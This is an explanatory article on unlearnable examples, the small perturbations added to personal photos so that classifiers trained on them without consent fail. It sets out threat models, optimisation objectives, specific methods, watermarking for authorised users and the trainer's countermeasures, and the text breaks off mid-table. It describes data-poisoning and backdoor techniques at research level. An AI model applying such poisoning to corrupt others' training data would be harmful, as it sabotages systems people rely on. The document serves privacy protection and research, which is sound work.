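# Unlearnable examples against unauthorised training on images: the threat model and how protection is measured

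## What are unlearnable examples meant to achieve?

Unlearnable examples are images that someone has altered, too slightly for people to notice, before publishing them. A classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) trained on these images does badly on ordinary ones. Researchers propose unlearnable examples as a defence for people whose photos are used for training without their consent.

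Suppose someone posts forty photos of themselves on a social network under their own name. A company scrapes the photos (copies them automatically), adds photos of ten thousand strangers, and trains a classifier to name the person in a photo. A year later, a shop camera photographs the same person, and the company's software identifies them by name. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) coined the term "unlearnable examples" and tested its method on a similar scenario. The protector is the person or service that alters the photos before they go online, and the trainer is the company that collects the photos and trains on them without permission.

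Clearview AI, a US company, scraped pictures of British residents from the web and social media into a database that its customers could use for facial recognition. The UK Information Commissioner fined the company £7.5m in May 2022, and according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), Clearview won permission for a further appeal in December 2025. Companies can also obtain photos without scraping. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that OkCupid neither told its users nor let them opt out. Clarifai's founder had asked for the photos because "OKCupid must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this", according to a message quoted in The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). A defence inside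 the image file is attractive partly because it stays with the photo, whether a stranger's program copies it or the website passes it on.

### Pictures, labels and loss

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is 784 numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel from 0 to 255. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, has 50,000 training pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. Each picture also has a label, one of ten classes such as "bird" or "truck". In the face example, the label is a person's name.

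The classifier is a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. For CIFAR-10 it takes in the 3,072 numbers and gives out ten probabilities, one per class. Training means adjusting the parameters until the probabilities fit the labels, and for that the trainer needs a measure of how badly they fit, called the loss. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label:

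L = −ln p

A model that assigns equal probability to each of ten classes gives the correct one p = 0.1 and has a loss of about 2.30. At p = 0.9 the loss is about 0.11. After each small batch of images, the training program calculates which direction of change in the parameters would raise the loss fastest, then takes a small step the other way. The update is θ ← θ − α∇L, where θ is the parameters, ∇L is the direction of steepest increase and α sets the step size. The program repeats this many thousands of times.

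A model can lower its training loss by using any pattern in the pixel values that predicts the labels, even one unrelated to what the picture shows. A large enough model can also memorise its training pictures. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that the model will work on new pictures. To check this, the trainer keeps some labelled pictures out of training, called the test set, and counts how many the finished model gets right. This is the number that matters commercially, because the company already knows who is in the photos it scraped and its customers will bring new ones.

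### The promise

Unlearnable examples are meant to make training seem to go well, with the loss falling as usual, but produce a model that fails on the test set. Huang and colleagues aim to reduce the model's accuracy on normal images to the level of random guessing, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. They also require the protected images to stay usable. For example, a protected selfie should have no obvious visual defects, so that its owner can still use it as a profile picture.

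The protector changes the pixel values by adding a perturbation, which is kept within a perturbation budget, most often 8/255 of the brightness range. With that budget, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Huang and colleagues assume, based on earlier research, that people do not see changes this small.

In experiments from 2021, perturbing the training images greatly reduced a network's accuracy, though not quite to the level of guessing. ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, classified 94.77% of unaltered test images correctly after training on the ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Accuracy fell to 19.93% when each training picture carried its own perturbation, and to 16.42% when all pictures of a class shared one. Chance on CIFAR-10 is 10%. On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, shared perturbations reduced the same network's accuracy from 70.50% to 3.95%. The weakest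 protection on CIFAR-10 was against an older network, VGG-11, which still reached 29.00% when each picture had its own perturbation. That is nearly three times chance, but a classifier that is wrong seven times in ten would probably still have little practical use.

Those 2021 figures are best read as what the method can do against a trainer who uses the altered images as they are, without trying to undo the protection. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes what followed as a cat-and-mouse contest, with some researchers building more robust perturbations and others finding ways to make the images learnable again.

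These results also come from experiments in which every training image carried a perturbation. Someone with forty photos can't ruin the whole model and probably doesn't want to, but they do want it to fail on photos of them. Huang and colleagues also tested this, on a collection of face photos in which 50 people had protected all their training pictures and 10,525 other people had protected none. The resulting model recognised new, unaltered photos of the 50 only 16% of the time, against 86% for everyone else.

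*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) describes the promise as follows. A model trained only on altered images should fail on ordinary ones, and a model trained on a mixture should do no better than one trained on the unaltered part alone. The hoped-for effect is to deter third parties from scraping altered images because those images do damage. The deterrent looks weaker than the promise, though, because if protected photos add nothing to a mixture, a trainer who scrapes them loses only some storage and computing time and has no strong reason to stop.

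### What the method does not do

An unlearnable photo looks the same as the original to a person, so anyone who knows the face can still recognise it. Tools such as blurring obscure identifying details in the picture, whereas unlearnable examples leave its visible content alone and interfere only with training on it. The difference matters for a case like Clearview's. If a company already has a good face-matching model and only wants to store a photo for later comparison, it doesn't train on that photo, so the perturbation has no training to disrupt.

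The name is also easily confused with machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a model that has already trained on them, often because privacy law gives someone a right to have their data erased. Li and colleagues call machine unlearning a corrective measure and unlearnable data a preventive one. The OkCupid case ended in a cruder correction. Clarifai said in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos and the facial-recognition models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). That was twelve years after the transfer, and The Next Web notes that nobody outside knows whether the models still exist in some derived or licensed form. Any remedy after training depends on the trainer's cooperation, or on a regulator who can compel it. A perturbation needs neither, but the protector has to add it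 before the photo goes online, so it can't protect photos that are already there.

Unlearnable examples are a form of data poisoning, the practice of tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology classifies poisoning by the kind of misbehaviour it causes, and NIST (2025) calls attacks that degrade a model's overall performance until it is unusable availability poisoning. In an early example, attackers sent spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The spam filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to reject legitimate messages. Unlearnable examples use availability poisoning to protect data. The literature also calls them availability attacks, delusive attacks or generalization attacks.

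In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to get a few chosen inputs wrong, such as one particular photo, and otherwise to work normally. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the picture. In BadNets, the 2017 work that introduced the idea, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to that class, and classified other pictures as well as a model without the backdoor. Huang and colleagues rule out backdoors as a means of protection because a model with a backdoor still performs well on clean images and so remains useful to the trainer.

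An attacker who plants a backdoor needs the model to appear to work normally. By contrast, NIST points out that ordinary performance monitoring usually detects availability poisoning because accuracy drops so far. It is unclear whether detection is bad for the protector. A trainer who notices the drop may discard the protected photos, which is what the protector wanted, or may look for a way around the perturbation.

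Two better-known tools, Glaze and Nightshade, target models that generate images from text, and they are not judged by clean test accuracy. *Glaze* (2023) tests whether imitations of an artist's style fail, as judged by artists and an automatic genre classifier. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) checks whether a poisoned generator draws the wrong thing, such as a cow when the prompt asks for a car.

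### From sabotage to protection

The technique started out as an attack. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) targets an older kind of classifier, the support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The attacker takes an image from one class, gives it the other's label, and adds it to the training set. The attacker then calculates which small change to the image's pixels would most increase the model's errors on a separate set of images, makes that change, recomputes the classifier and repeats. With 100 training images of handwritten digits, one such image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

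Biggio and colleagues were concerned with spam filters and malware detectors, not privacy. Their attack would not have suited a photo owner because it adds a new image with a false label and visibly changes that image. For example, the foot of a 7 straightens until the digit resembles a 1.

Neural networks proved harder to poison. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier attempts lowered their accuracy only slightly and often produced images that stood out from the clean ones. *Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) introduced a much more effective method, DeepConfuse, by dropping the assumption that the attacker can alter only a few training images. DeepConfuse altered every image slightly and left the labels unchanged. One network generated the perturbations, and it learned to make a second network, which stood in for the victim's classifier, fail on clean images.

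On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255, accuracy on clean test images fell from 77.28% to 28.77%. On a two-class task, telling bulbuls from jellyfish, it fell from 88.5% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The largest drop, from 99.32% to 0.25%, was on handwritten digits, but the budget there was nearly ten times larger, at 0.3 of the brightness range. Guessing would give about 10% on that task, so the model had learned to misclassify digits consistently rather than failing to learn.

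It is not entirely clear who first thought of using this for protection. Li and colleagues date the beginning of unlearnable data to Huang and colleagues' paper, which seems right for the name and the focus on personal photos. Huang and colleagues credit the first attempt at this kind of protection to Fawkes, a 2020 tool that alters face photos to defeat unauthorised recognition. But two years before Huang and colleagues' paper, Feng and colleagues had already described an organisation that agrees to release internal data for academic research but does not want the recipient to build a good model from it, though they treated whoever alters the images as the attacker, while Huang and colleagues called the same party the defender.

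The change in who uses the method matters more than its new name, because an individual controls less of the training data. The organisation in Feng and colleagues' example holds the whole dataset and can alter every image before anyone else sees it. Someone with forty photos on a social network can alter only those photos and can't control which other images the trainer combines them with.

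## Who is the adversary, and what can each side do?

The adversary is the trainer, who wants an accurate classifier. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for keeping knowledge out of models, gives the trainer full control over the model's architecture, starting parameters and training procedure. The trainer can also discard any of the collected images. The protector controls the photos only until they go online.

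### The order of moves

Most experiments follow the same four moves:

1. The protector adds a perturbation to each image, within the perturbation budget, and leaves the labels alone.
2. The protector publishes the images and cannot alter them again.
3. The trainer collects them with correct labels and trains a classifier on them.
4. The classifier sorts new, unaltered images, and the protector hopes that it gets them wrong.

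Correct labels are a fair assumption for the person with forty photos, because they posted them under their own name. The last move is less realistic, because researchers have unaltered test images and a real trainer may not. If the trainer sets aside some of the scraped photos as a test set, those photos carry perturbations too. In *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023), a model trained on protected pictures of cats and dogs scored above 60% on test pictures with the same kind of perturbation, about as well as a model trained and tested on unaltered pictures. On unaltered pictures, the protected model scored 12.21%. A trainer with no clean photos could sell that model believing it works.

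Huang and colleagues assume that the protector has full access to the images to be protected but cannot see the rest of the trainer's dataset, interfere with training or modify the images later. This describes the person with forty photos well, but the main experiments gave the protector more data. Huang and colleagues computed sample-wise perturbations (a separate one for each picture) from the whole CIFAR-10 training set and class-wise ones (one shared by all pictures of a class) from 20% of it. The accuracies of 19.93% and 16.42% therefore apply to a protector who can see much or all of the trainer's data.

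### The two-level objective

Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *APBench*, a benchmark that compares protection methods and countermeasures under the same conditions, write the protector's aim as one optimisation problem inside another:

max over δ of E_test[ L(f(x; θ(δ)), y) ]

where θ(δ) = arg min over θ of E_train[ L(f(x + δ_x; θ), y) ], and ‖δ_x‖ ≤ ε for every x

Here x is an image, y is its label, and L is the loss. The classifier has parameters θ and output f(x; θ). E is the average over unaltered test images in the first line and over the training images in the second. δ_x is the perturbation on image x, δ is the full set of perturbations, and ε is the perturbation budget.

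The second line is the trainer's problem, which is to find the parameters with the lowest loss on the altered images. In the first line, the protector looks for the perturbation δ, within the budget, that makes those parameters do worst on ordinary images. The protector can influence the parameters only through δ.

To test a set of perturbations, the protector has to train a whole classifier on the perturbed images. To improve the set, they would need to know how each small change to a pixel affects the outcome of thousands of training steps. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a direct solution intractable for deep networks, so practical methods use approximations. The protector also doesn't have the trainer's classifier or test images, so they use a surrogate model in place of the classifier and their own pictures, or similar ones, in place of the test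 images.

Maximising the loss is more ambitious than reducing the classifier to guessing. With ten classes, guessing gives a loss of 2.30, but a model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. Fully maximising the loss would therefore produce a classifier that is reliably wrong. Some methods push accuracy slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. In Qin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, TAP (targeted adversarial poisoning) reduced it to 6.27%.

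The trainer has an objective too:

min over g of E_test[ L(f(x; θ), y) ], where θ = g(published images)

The symbol g stands for the whole training procedure, including anything the trainer does to the images beforehand. The protector's formula assumes one particular g, ordinary loss minimisation, but the trainer chooses g after the protector has finished. Zhang, Xia and colleagues say the protector would ideally have an upper limit on the model's accuracy that holds with high probability for every training algorithm. In practice, researchers can test only a finite number of models. Some recent work proves a limit for a specified set of models, but the protector cannot ensure that the trainer's model is in that set.

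### A game with one round

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, describe the standard contest as a security game, a format borrowed from cryptography. The protector draws labelled images X from a population of pictures and alters them to produce X′. The trainer receives X′ with the labels and trains a model, which is then tested on a fresh, unaltered picture from the same population. The protector wins if the model mislabels this picture and a judge, called an oracle, accepts that X′ is close to X.

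A protected picture must still look acceptable, since otherwise the protector could prevent training by publishing grey rectangles. Experiments enforce this with a numerical limit on the change, and methods differ in what they limit. The usual limit of 8/255 applies to each pixel value separately. Qin and colleagues list two methods, LSP and AR, that instead limit the overall size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Their limits are 1.30 and 1.00, with brightness running from 0 to 1. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture change by the full 8/255, the overall size is about 1.74. LSP and AR therefore change the picture less in total than this, but they can change some values by much more than 8/255. A third method, OPS, changes a single pixel by any amount.

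None of these numbers guarantees that a person would accept the picture. *DiffUE* (2026) points out that stronger noise protects better but spoils images for photographers, artists and social media users, and that pixel noise can also cause compression artefacts. The protector therefore can't simply raise the budget when protection is weak.

Papers differ on which side they call the attacker. Huang and colleagues use the term for the trainer, while Radiya-Dixit and colleagues use it for the protector and call the trainer the defender, though they acknowledge that the trainer threatens people's privacy.

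The game leaves out the website where the images are published. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to protect images by disrupting AI systems, allows for changes between publication and use, such as re-encoding. A perturbation therefore has to work on whatever version of the file the trainer gets. The game also ends after one round, whereas a real trainer can keep the photos and try again with better methods.

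### What each side knows

A protector rarely knows which network the trainer will use, so the realistic case is black-box, in which they have only surrogate models to work with. This is harder than having white-box access, meaning access to the network's internals, which is what makes someone attacking a finished model most dangerous. Outside image generation, the survey by Zhang, Chen and colleagues lists 33 methods for making unlearnable examples and classifies 31 of them as black-box.

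Protectors have so far lost little by not knowing the trainer's architecture. In Qin and colleagues' 2023 tests on CIFAR-10, the protector computed perturbations with a ResNet-18. When the trainer also used a ResNet-18, accuracy was 20.78% for error-minimising perturbations (EM), Huang and colleagues' method, and 17.47% for a more robust version, REM. When the trainer used one of four other networks, accuracy was between 13.60% and 15.62% for EM and between 16.26% and 21.45% for REM. LSP, AR and OPS need no surrogate model. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that its perturbations lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 with every architecture tested. Pretrained models may be a bigger obstacle because, according to Zhang, Chen and colleagues, what they have already learned weakens traditional unlearnable examples.

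Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that users probably cannot access the trainer's model, so they will not know whether their perturbations worked.

The trainer may know more than the simplest experiments assume. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) describes two tests for whether a dataset is protected, and both detected all the major methods of the time. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, looked for the individual protected images in a mixed collection. They found that a model fits the protected images sooner than the clean ones, so a trainer can use this difference to pick them out. If the protection tool is public, the trainer may also have a copy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues write that protection claims fail most often against trainers who know about the protection, and that success against an unaware trainer is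 weak evidence of success against an informed one.

Many experiments also assume that every image in the dataset carries a perturbation. *Unlearnable Clusters* defends this by supposing that the protector is a social network that alters all its users' uploads. It argues that the network has no reason to leave any image out if the technique is reliable. The assumption holds for a trainer who copies only from that network. But the same paper describes Clearview as having scraped Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and millions of other websites. No single company could protect all of those, so most real collections would contain both protected and unprotected images.

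### Whose labels?

To make class-wise perturbations, the protector has to decide what the classes are. For someone protecting forty photos of themselves, the obvious class is their name, so all forty get the same pattern. If the trainer instead wants to estimate people's ages, photos from different years belong to different classes but carry the same pattern. The pattern then no longer predicts the label, and the model has to learn from the face itself.

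Sample-wise perturbations often have the same weakness, because the protector uses each image's label to compute them. Li and colleagues list 19 methods for protecting images against classifiers, 17 of which need labels.

*Unlearnable Clusters* uses the term label-consistency for the usual assumption that the protector and the trainer label the images the same way. It proposes a label-agnostic setting, in which the protector doesn't know how the trainer will label them. It tests four earlier methods in this setting by making perturbations for CIFAR-10 with labels predicted by a model trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with different categories, while the trainer uses the ten original labels. All four methods failed in this test, though they were very effective when the labels matched.

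The proposed solution groups images by appearance. A surrogate model converts each image into a list of features, and a standard clustering algorithm sorts the images into ten groups with similar features. For each group, a small network learns a single perturbation that moves the group's features towards the centre of a different group. Similar images therefore still carry a misleading pattern however the trainer relabels them.

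On a collection of 37 breeds of cats and dogs, a ResNet-18 trained on clean pictures reached 62.31% accuracy. With mismatched labels, Huang and colleagues' method reduced this only to 52.96%. The best version of the cluster method, which uses OpenAI's CLIP as its surrogate, reduced it to 4.69%, close to the 2.7% expected from guessing. The protection was less complete on other collections. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 77.76% to 39.78%, while guessing would give 1%.

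The cluster method is also the only one of the 33 that Zhang, Chen and colleagues credit with a test on systems its developers did not control. The developers uploaded protected pictures of cars to two commercial training services, whose network and settings they did not know. Accuracy fell from 48.45% to 22.47% on Microsoft Azure and from 83.74% to 11.49% on Baidu's PaddlePaddle. This is better evidence than another run on CIFAR-10, but the tests used a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual one, and the platforms' "fastest training" setting.

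A trainer can also change the task. Ye, Su and Qian (2025) found in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* that protected images still worked well for training semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel by the kind of object it belongs to. This should matter to a photographer who wants no training on their work, though it may not matter to someone who fears only face recognition.

### Telling authorised users

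A laboratory may license a protected dataset without being told about the perturbations. Its model will then fail too, and the laboratory may well suspect sabotage. Detection tests are a poor way to settle such a dispute because they differ between protection methods and offer no proof. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead add a watermark, a second hidden pattern that anyone with the key can detect.

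In one example, Alice's company owns dashcam footage and wants to let non-profit researchers, but not unlicensed companies, use some of it. Alice publishes the protected frames openly. Bob's laboratory signs an agreement and receives a secret key. It then checks the watermark and runs Alice's program to remove the perturbations. Chad downloads the same files without a key, and the model he trains on them performs poorly.

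The key is a list of numbers, one for each of the d pixel values in an image. The detector multiplies each pixel value by its key number and adds up the results. For an ordinary image, the positive and negative terms largely cancel. To mark an image, Alice shifts q of its pixel values by up to ε_w each in the direction that raises the total. This adds about q × ε_w to the total. The detector reports a watermark if the total is above a set threshold.

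Zhu and colleagues prove how large q has to be. In the simplest case, where the watermark goes on top of finished perturbations, a marked image scores higher than an unmarked one with probability above 1 − 2ω if

q > (1/ε_w) √(2d ln(1/ω))

For 90% certainty with ε_w = 8/255, this comes to about 30,000 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photo. For a CIFAR-10 picture it comes to about 4,300, which is more than the 3,072 values the picture contains. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the small pictures in the main experiments, although detection still worked on them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary.

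In those experiments, adding a watermark on top of Huang and colleagues' perturbations did not weaken the protection. With 2,000 marked values, the detector scored a marked image above an unmarked one 99.92% of the time, and the trained model's accuracy was 9.06%. The drawback is that the two changes add up to as much as 16/255 on some values.

Alice can avoid this by using some pixel values for the watermark and the rest for the perturbation, but she has to leave enough for the perturbation. With 2,000 marked values, detection was perfect and accuracy was 10.03%. With 2,500, only 572 values were left for the perturbation, accuracy rose to 88.78% and the protection was lost. TAP's protection weakened much earlier, and accuracy was already 21.87% with 1,000 marked values.

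*Learnability Lock* (Peng and Chen, 2022) used a key before Wang and colleagues did, altering each class with a transformation that a key holder can reverse. Wang and colleagues consider what happens if someone steals the key, removes the perturbations and passes on the clean images. The owner then needs a watermark that still works after the perturbations are gone. Simply combining the two patterns causes interference. In one test, perturbations raised the share of watermark bits the extractor misread from 0.39% to 7.51%. Wang and colleagues therefore use two extractors, one for images with perturbations and one for images without, and accept a match from either.

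All of these schemes suit an organisation that can issue keys and sign agreements. An individual's situation differs from the experiments on this point and on most others:

| Common assumption | A real photo-sharer | A real scraper |
|---|---|---|
| Every training image carries a perturbation | Can alter only their own new uploads, not old photos or ones that friends post | Combines photos from many people and sites |
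| The protector can compute perturbations from the training set | Has their own photos and whatever is public | Keeps the dataset private |
| Altered images stay close to the originals | Has to decide whether a photo still looks good enough to post | Doesn't need the photo to look good |
| Files reach the trainer as the protector made them | Can't stop a website from re-encoding an upload | May receive a compressed copy with a weaker perturbation |
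| The trainer has correct labels | Often supplies them by posting under their own name | Can take names from account pages, but may have to label other photos itself |
| Both sides use the same labels and task | Can guess that a face-recognition company will use names, but not what others will do | Chooses labels and a task to suit its product |
| A surrogate resembles the trainer's model | Never sees the model or learns whether protection worked | Can use any network, including a pretrained one |
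| The trainer doesn't know about the protection | Probably relies on a publicly available tool | Can test for perturbations, then drop or clean the images |
| The trainer trains once | Can't update copies that a scraper already has | Can keep the files and retrain years later |
| Authorised users receive a key | Has no practical way to issue keys to friends or apps | Has no key unless it obtains a leaked or stolen one |

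## How can an invisible change stop a model from learning?

The main methods replace the two-level objective with an easier problem and count on its solution also causing errors on ordinary images.

### Error-minimising perturbations

The protector wants a high loss on test images, but EM works by making the loss on the training images as low as possible. Huang and colleagues write the problem as

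min over θ of E_train[ min over δ_x of L(f(x + δ_x; θ), y) ], where ‖δ_x‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the surrogate model, a ResNet-18. Its parameters θ and the perturbations δ_x both change to lower the same loss. The test images don't appear in the formula.

With sample-wise perturbations on CIFAR-10, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Train the surrogate for ten steps, each on a small batch of images with their current perturbations.
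2. For every image, calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel value would reduce the surrogate's loss. Move each value by 0.8 brightness levels in that direction, and do this 20 times.
3. After each move, clip the perturbation to the budget by pulling back any value that is now more than 8 levels from the original.
4. Measure the surrogate's error rate on the altered images. Stop if it is below 1%, and otherwise return to step 1.

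Steps 2 and 3 are a standard procedure called projected gradient descent (PGD). It resembles ordinary training, except that it changes the pixel values and keeps the parameters fixed. Twenty changes of 0.8 levels add up to 16 levels, just enough to take a pixel value from one end of the budget to the other.

Huang and colleagues limit the surrogate's training between rounds, probably because a fully trained surrogate would fit the images without the perturbations, leaving them very little loss to remove. For class-wise perturbations, the algorithm builds one pattern from all the images in a class, taking a single step per image, and stops at an error rate of 10%. This takes about 10% of the time needed to train an ordinary model, compared with 60% for the sample-wise version.

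An image with a loss near zero barely changes the model's parameters. If the model gives the correct label a probability p, training on the image pushes that label's score up with a strength of 1 − p. This strength is 0.9 at p = 0.1 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. The pushes on the other labels' scores also shrink as p rises.

This describes the surrogate at the end of the algorithm, but the trainer starts with a fresh network. That network's loss on the protected images starts high, so it does learn from them at first. It can lower the loss quickly by learning to use the perturbation. Once it has done so, the loss is close to zero, and learning what the picture shows can lower it very little further.

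Huang and colleagues applied this reasoning mainly to class-wise perturbations, where the same pattern always comes with the same label. They found that even random noise worked to some extent if all images of a class shared it. The network learned nothing useful after about the 15th pass through the data, although a trainer who stopped earlier could still get a usable model. EM remained effective throughout training. In the sample-wise case, they saw no explicit link between perturbation and label, and suggested that the model doesn't learn from images with a low loss. Later tests found that sample-wise perturbations are linked to labels too.

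### Features of the wrong class

TAP works in the opposite direction, by raising the loss. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, started from adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a finished model misclassifies them. Their targeted version solves

min over δ_x of L(f(x + δ_x; θ*), g(y)), where ‖δ_x‖ ≤ ε

The surrogate's parameters θ* come from training on clean images and then stay fixed. The function g replaces each label with a wrong one. On CIFAR-10, it moves each label three places down the list of classes, so pictures of cats shift towards "frog" and pictures of frogs towards "truck". The loss for the correct label rises as the loss for the wrong one falls.

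The altered picture still looks like a cat and has the label "cat", but it now contains features that the surrogate uses to recognise frogs. A model trained on such pictures learns to associate those features with "cat", so it classifies real frogs as cats. Fowl and colleagues found that trained models confused the pairs of classes the protector had chosen.

The trainer's model still learns something in this case. A ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the altered training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the same images without their perturbations. To check that the perturbations contained real features, Fowl and colleagues relabelled each altered image with the class that the surrogate assigned to it. Accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25% to 78.98%. When they also removed every picture of a cat, the trained model could still recognise cats, which it had learned to do from pictures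 of aeroplanes altered towards "cat".

These features are real but fragile. When the surrogate had been trained to resist small pixel changes, its perturbations gave almost no protection, and the trainer's model reached 81.79% accuracy.

Huang and colleagues had also tried error-maximising noise and found that it did not stop a network from learning when each image had its own noise. Like Fowl and colleagues, they used a ResNet-18 surrogate trained on clean images and a budget of 8/255. But they ran 20 steps of PGD, while Fowl and colleagues ran 250 and also applied random changes such as crops and flips while computing the perturbations. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, attribute the different results to the number of steps.

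That is probably most of the explanation. In Fowl and colleagues' tests, accuracy was 76.35% with a one-step method, 16.53% after 50 steps, 9.87% after 100 and 6.25% after 250. They did not try 20 steps, so it is unclear how much protection Huang and colleagues' recipe should have given. The random crops and flips seem to matter little, since leaving them out raised accuracy only from 6.17% to 6.96% in a test with a different optimiser.

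Luck may also have played a part, because without a chosen wrong class the result depends on the random starting point. Fowl and colleagues say that their figures for this version come from one of their better sets of perturbations. They suspect that a bad start pushes images from many classes towards the same few wrong ones. The added features would then predict the label poorly, so the model would not learn to rely on them. Choosing a different wrong class for each label avoids the problem.

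### Patterns made without a trained surrogate

The neural tangent generalization attack (NTGA) uses a formula to predict a network's output instead of training a surrogate. The formula relies on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly two images would change a network's parameters, as Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) explain in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*. For extremely wide networks, the kernel gives the average prediction after a chosen amount of training. The protector can therefore adjust the perturbations to raise the loss on held-out images without training a network each time.

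*What Makes Your Data Unavailable To Deep Learning?* (2022) introduces LSP, which generates perturbations using only the images' labels and size. For CIFAR-10, each class gets its own list of 25 values, each either high or low, and each image gets a randomly varied copy of its class's list. The program arranges the 25 numbers in a five-by-five grid, enlarges each into a block of 8 by 8 pixels, crops the result to the size of the image and reduces its intensity until it is faint. Making perturbations for all 50,000 images takes less than three seconds and needs no graphics processor.

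In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022), each perturbation comes from an autoregressive process, a rule that computes each value from the ones before it. Images of the same class share a rule but start from different random values, so their perturbations look different.

Suppose the rule for one class is "repeat the previous value", which gives + + + + or − − − −, and the rule for another is "reverse the previous value", which gives + − + − or − + − +. You can't tell the class from any single position, because each can be plus or minus in both classes. But adding each value to its neighbour always gives zero in the second class and never in the first. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, can easily learn relations like this between neighbouring pixels because they slide small filters across the picture.

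OPS is the simplest of these methods. Its single altered pixel has the same position and value in every image of a class.

### An example with two features

A small calculation shows how a model can learn an added pattern in place of a real one. Suppose each image has a label y, either +1 or −1, and a true feature x₁ that equals y for 90% of images and −y for the other 10%. The protector adds a second feature, x₂, which always equals y/2. In unprotected images, x₂ is 0.

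A linear classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the label from its sign. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights, measured by w₁² + w₂², that give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This requires

w₁ + w₂/2 ≥ 1 for the 90%

−w₁ + w₂/2 ≥ 1 for the 10%

Adding the two lines gives w₂ ≥ 2. At w₂ = 2, both lines hold only if w₁ = 0, so the smallest possible weights are 0 for the true feature and 2 for the added one. The classifier relies entirely on the added feature, although it is only half as large as the true one, because it always matches the label in the altered images. This classifier gets every altered image right, but an unaltered image has x₂ = 0 and so scores 0 whatever it shows, and the classifier can only guess. Without the added feature, it could have used the sign of x₁ and been right 90% of the time.

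The example leaves out how the weights change during training. If both start at zero, the first training step changes the true feature's weight and the added feature's weight in the ratio 0.8 to 0.5, so the true feature has more influence at first. The added feature becomes more influential later, as training reduces the error on the 10% of images that the true feature misclassifies. This may be why early stopping helped against Huang and colleagues' random class-wise noise.

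Training on the usual loss, −ln p, also never reaches the maximum-margin answer, in which w₁ is 0. The weight w₂ keeps growing, but w₁ settles at ½ ln 9, or about 1.1. The model would therefore still label 90% of images with x₂ = 0 correctly. But a real image is unlikely to have x₂ at exactly 0, because it will resemble the added pattern slightly by accident. Once w₂ has reached 20, an accidental x₂ of 0.1 contributes 2 to the score and can outweigh the true feature.

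A deep network also differs in that it builds its own features from the pixels and can memorise the awkward 10%. The example fits TAP less well, because the features that TAP adds do occur in ordinary images of a different class.

### Are the perturbations shortcuts?

In the example, the added feature is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is absent from ordinary images. *What Makes Your Data Unavailable To Deep Learning?* proposes that real perturbations work the same way. It tests this by separating the perturbations from the pictures, giving each one the label of its picture, and training a linear model on them. If a model this simple can sort the perturbations by label, they are linearly separable, and a deep network should also learn them easily.

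The linear model fitted 100% of the perturbations from DeepConfuse, NTGA, EM and targeted TAP, and 91.5% of those from untargeted TAP, but only 49.9% of the clean images. The EM perturbations were sample-wise, so perturbations can have a consistent link with the label even when each image has its own.

*What Makes Your Data Unavailable To Deep Learning?* then reverses the test with LSP, whose perturbations are separable by design. They lowered accuracy about as well as the established methods. The paper's results show that a pattern must also survive whatever the trainer routinely does to the images, so its conclusion that separability is sufficient is too strong. When the noise came from the same separable points but was not enlarged into blocks, models trained with ordinary random crops and flips still reached high accuracy.

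Separability is not necessary either. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the test with newer methods, a linear model could fit only 39.58% of AR perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean images. The following table combines their results with the times Liu and colleagues measured for making a full set of CIFAR-10 perturbations.

| Method | What it adds | Linear model's accuracy on the perturbations | Time to make them |
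|---|---|---|---|
| EM (sample-wise) | Whatever lowers the surrogate's loss | 100% | 28 minutes |
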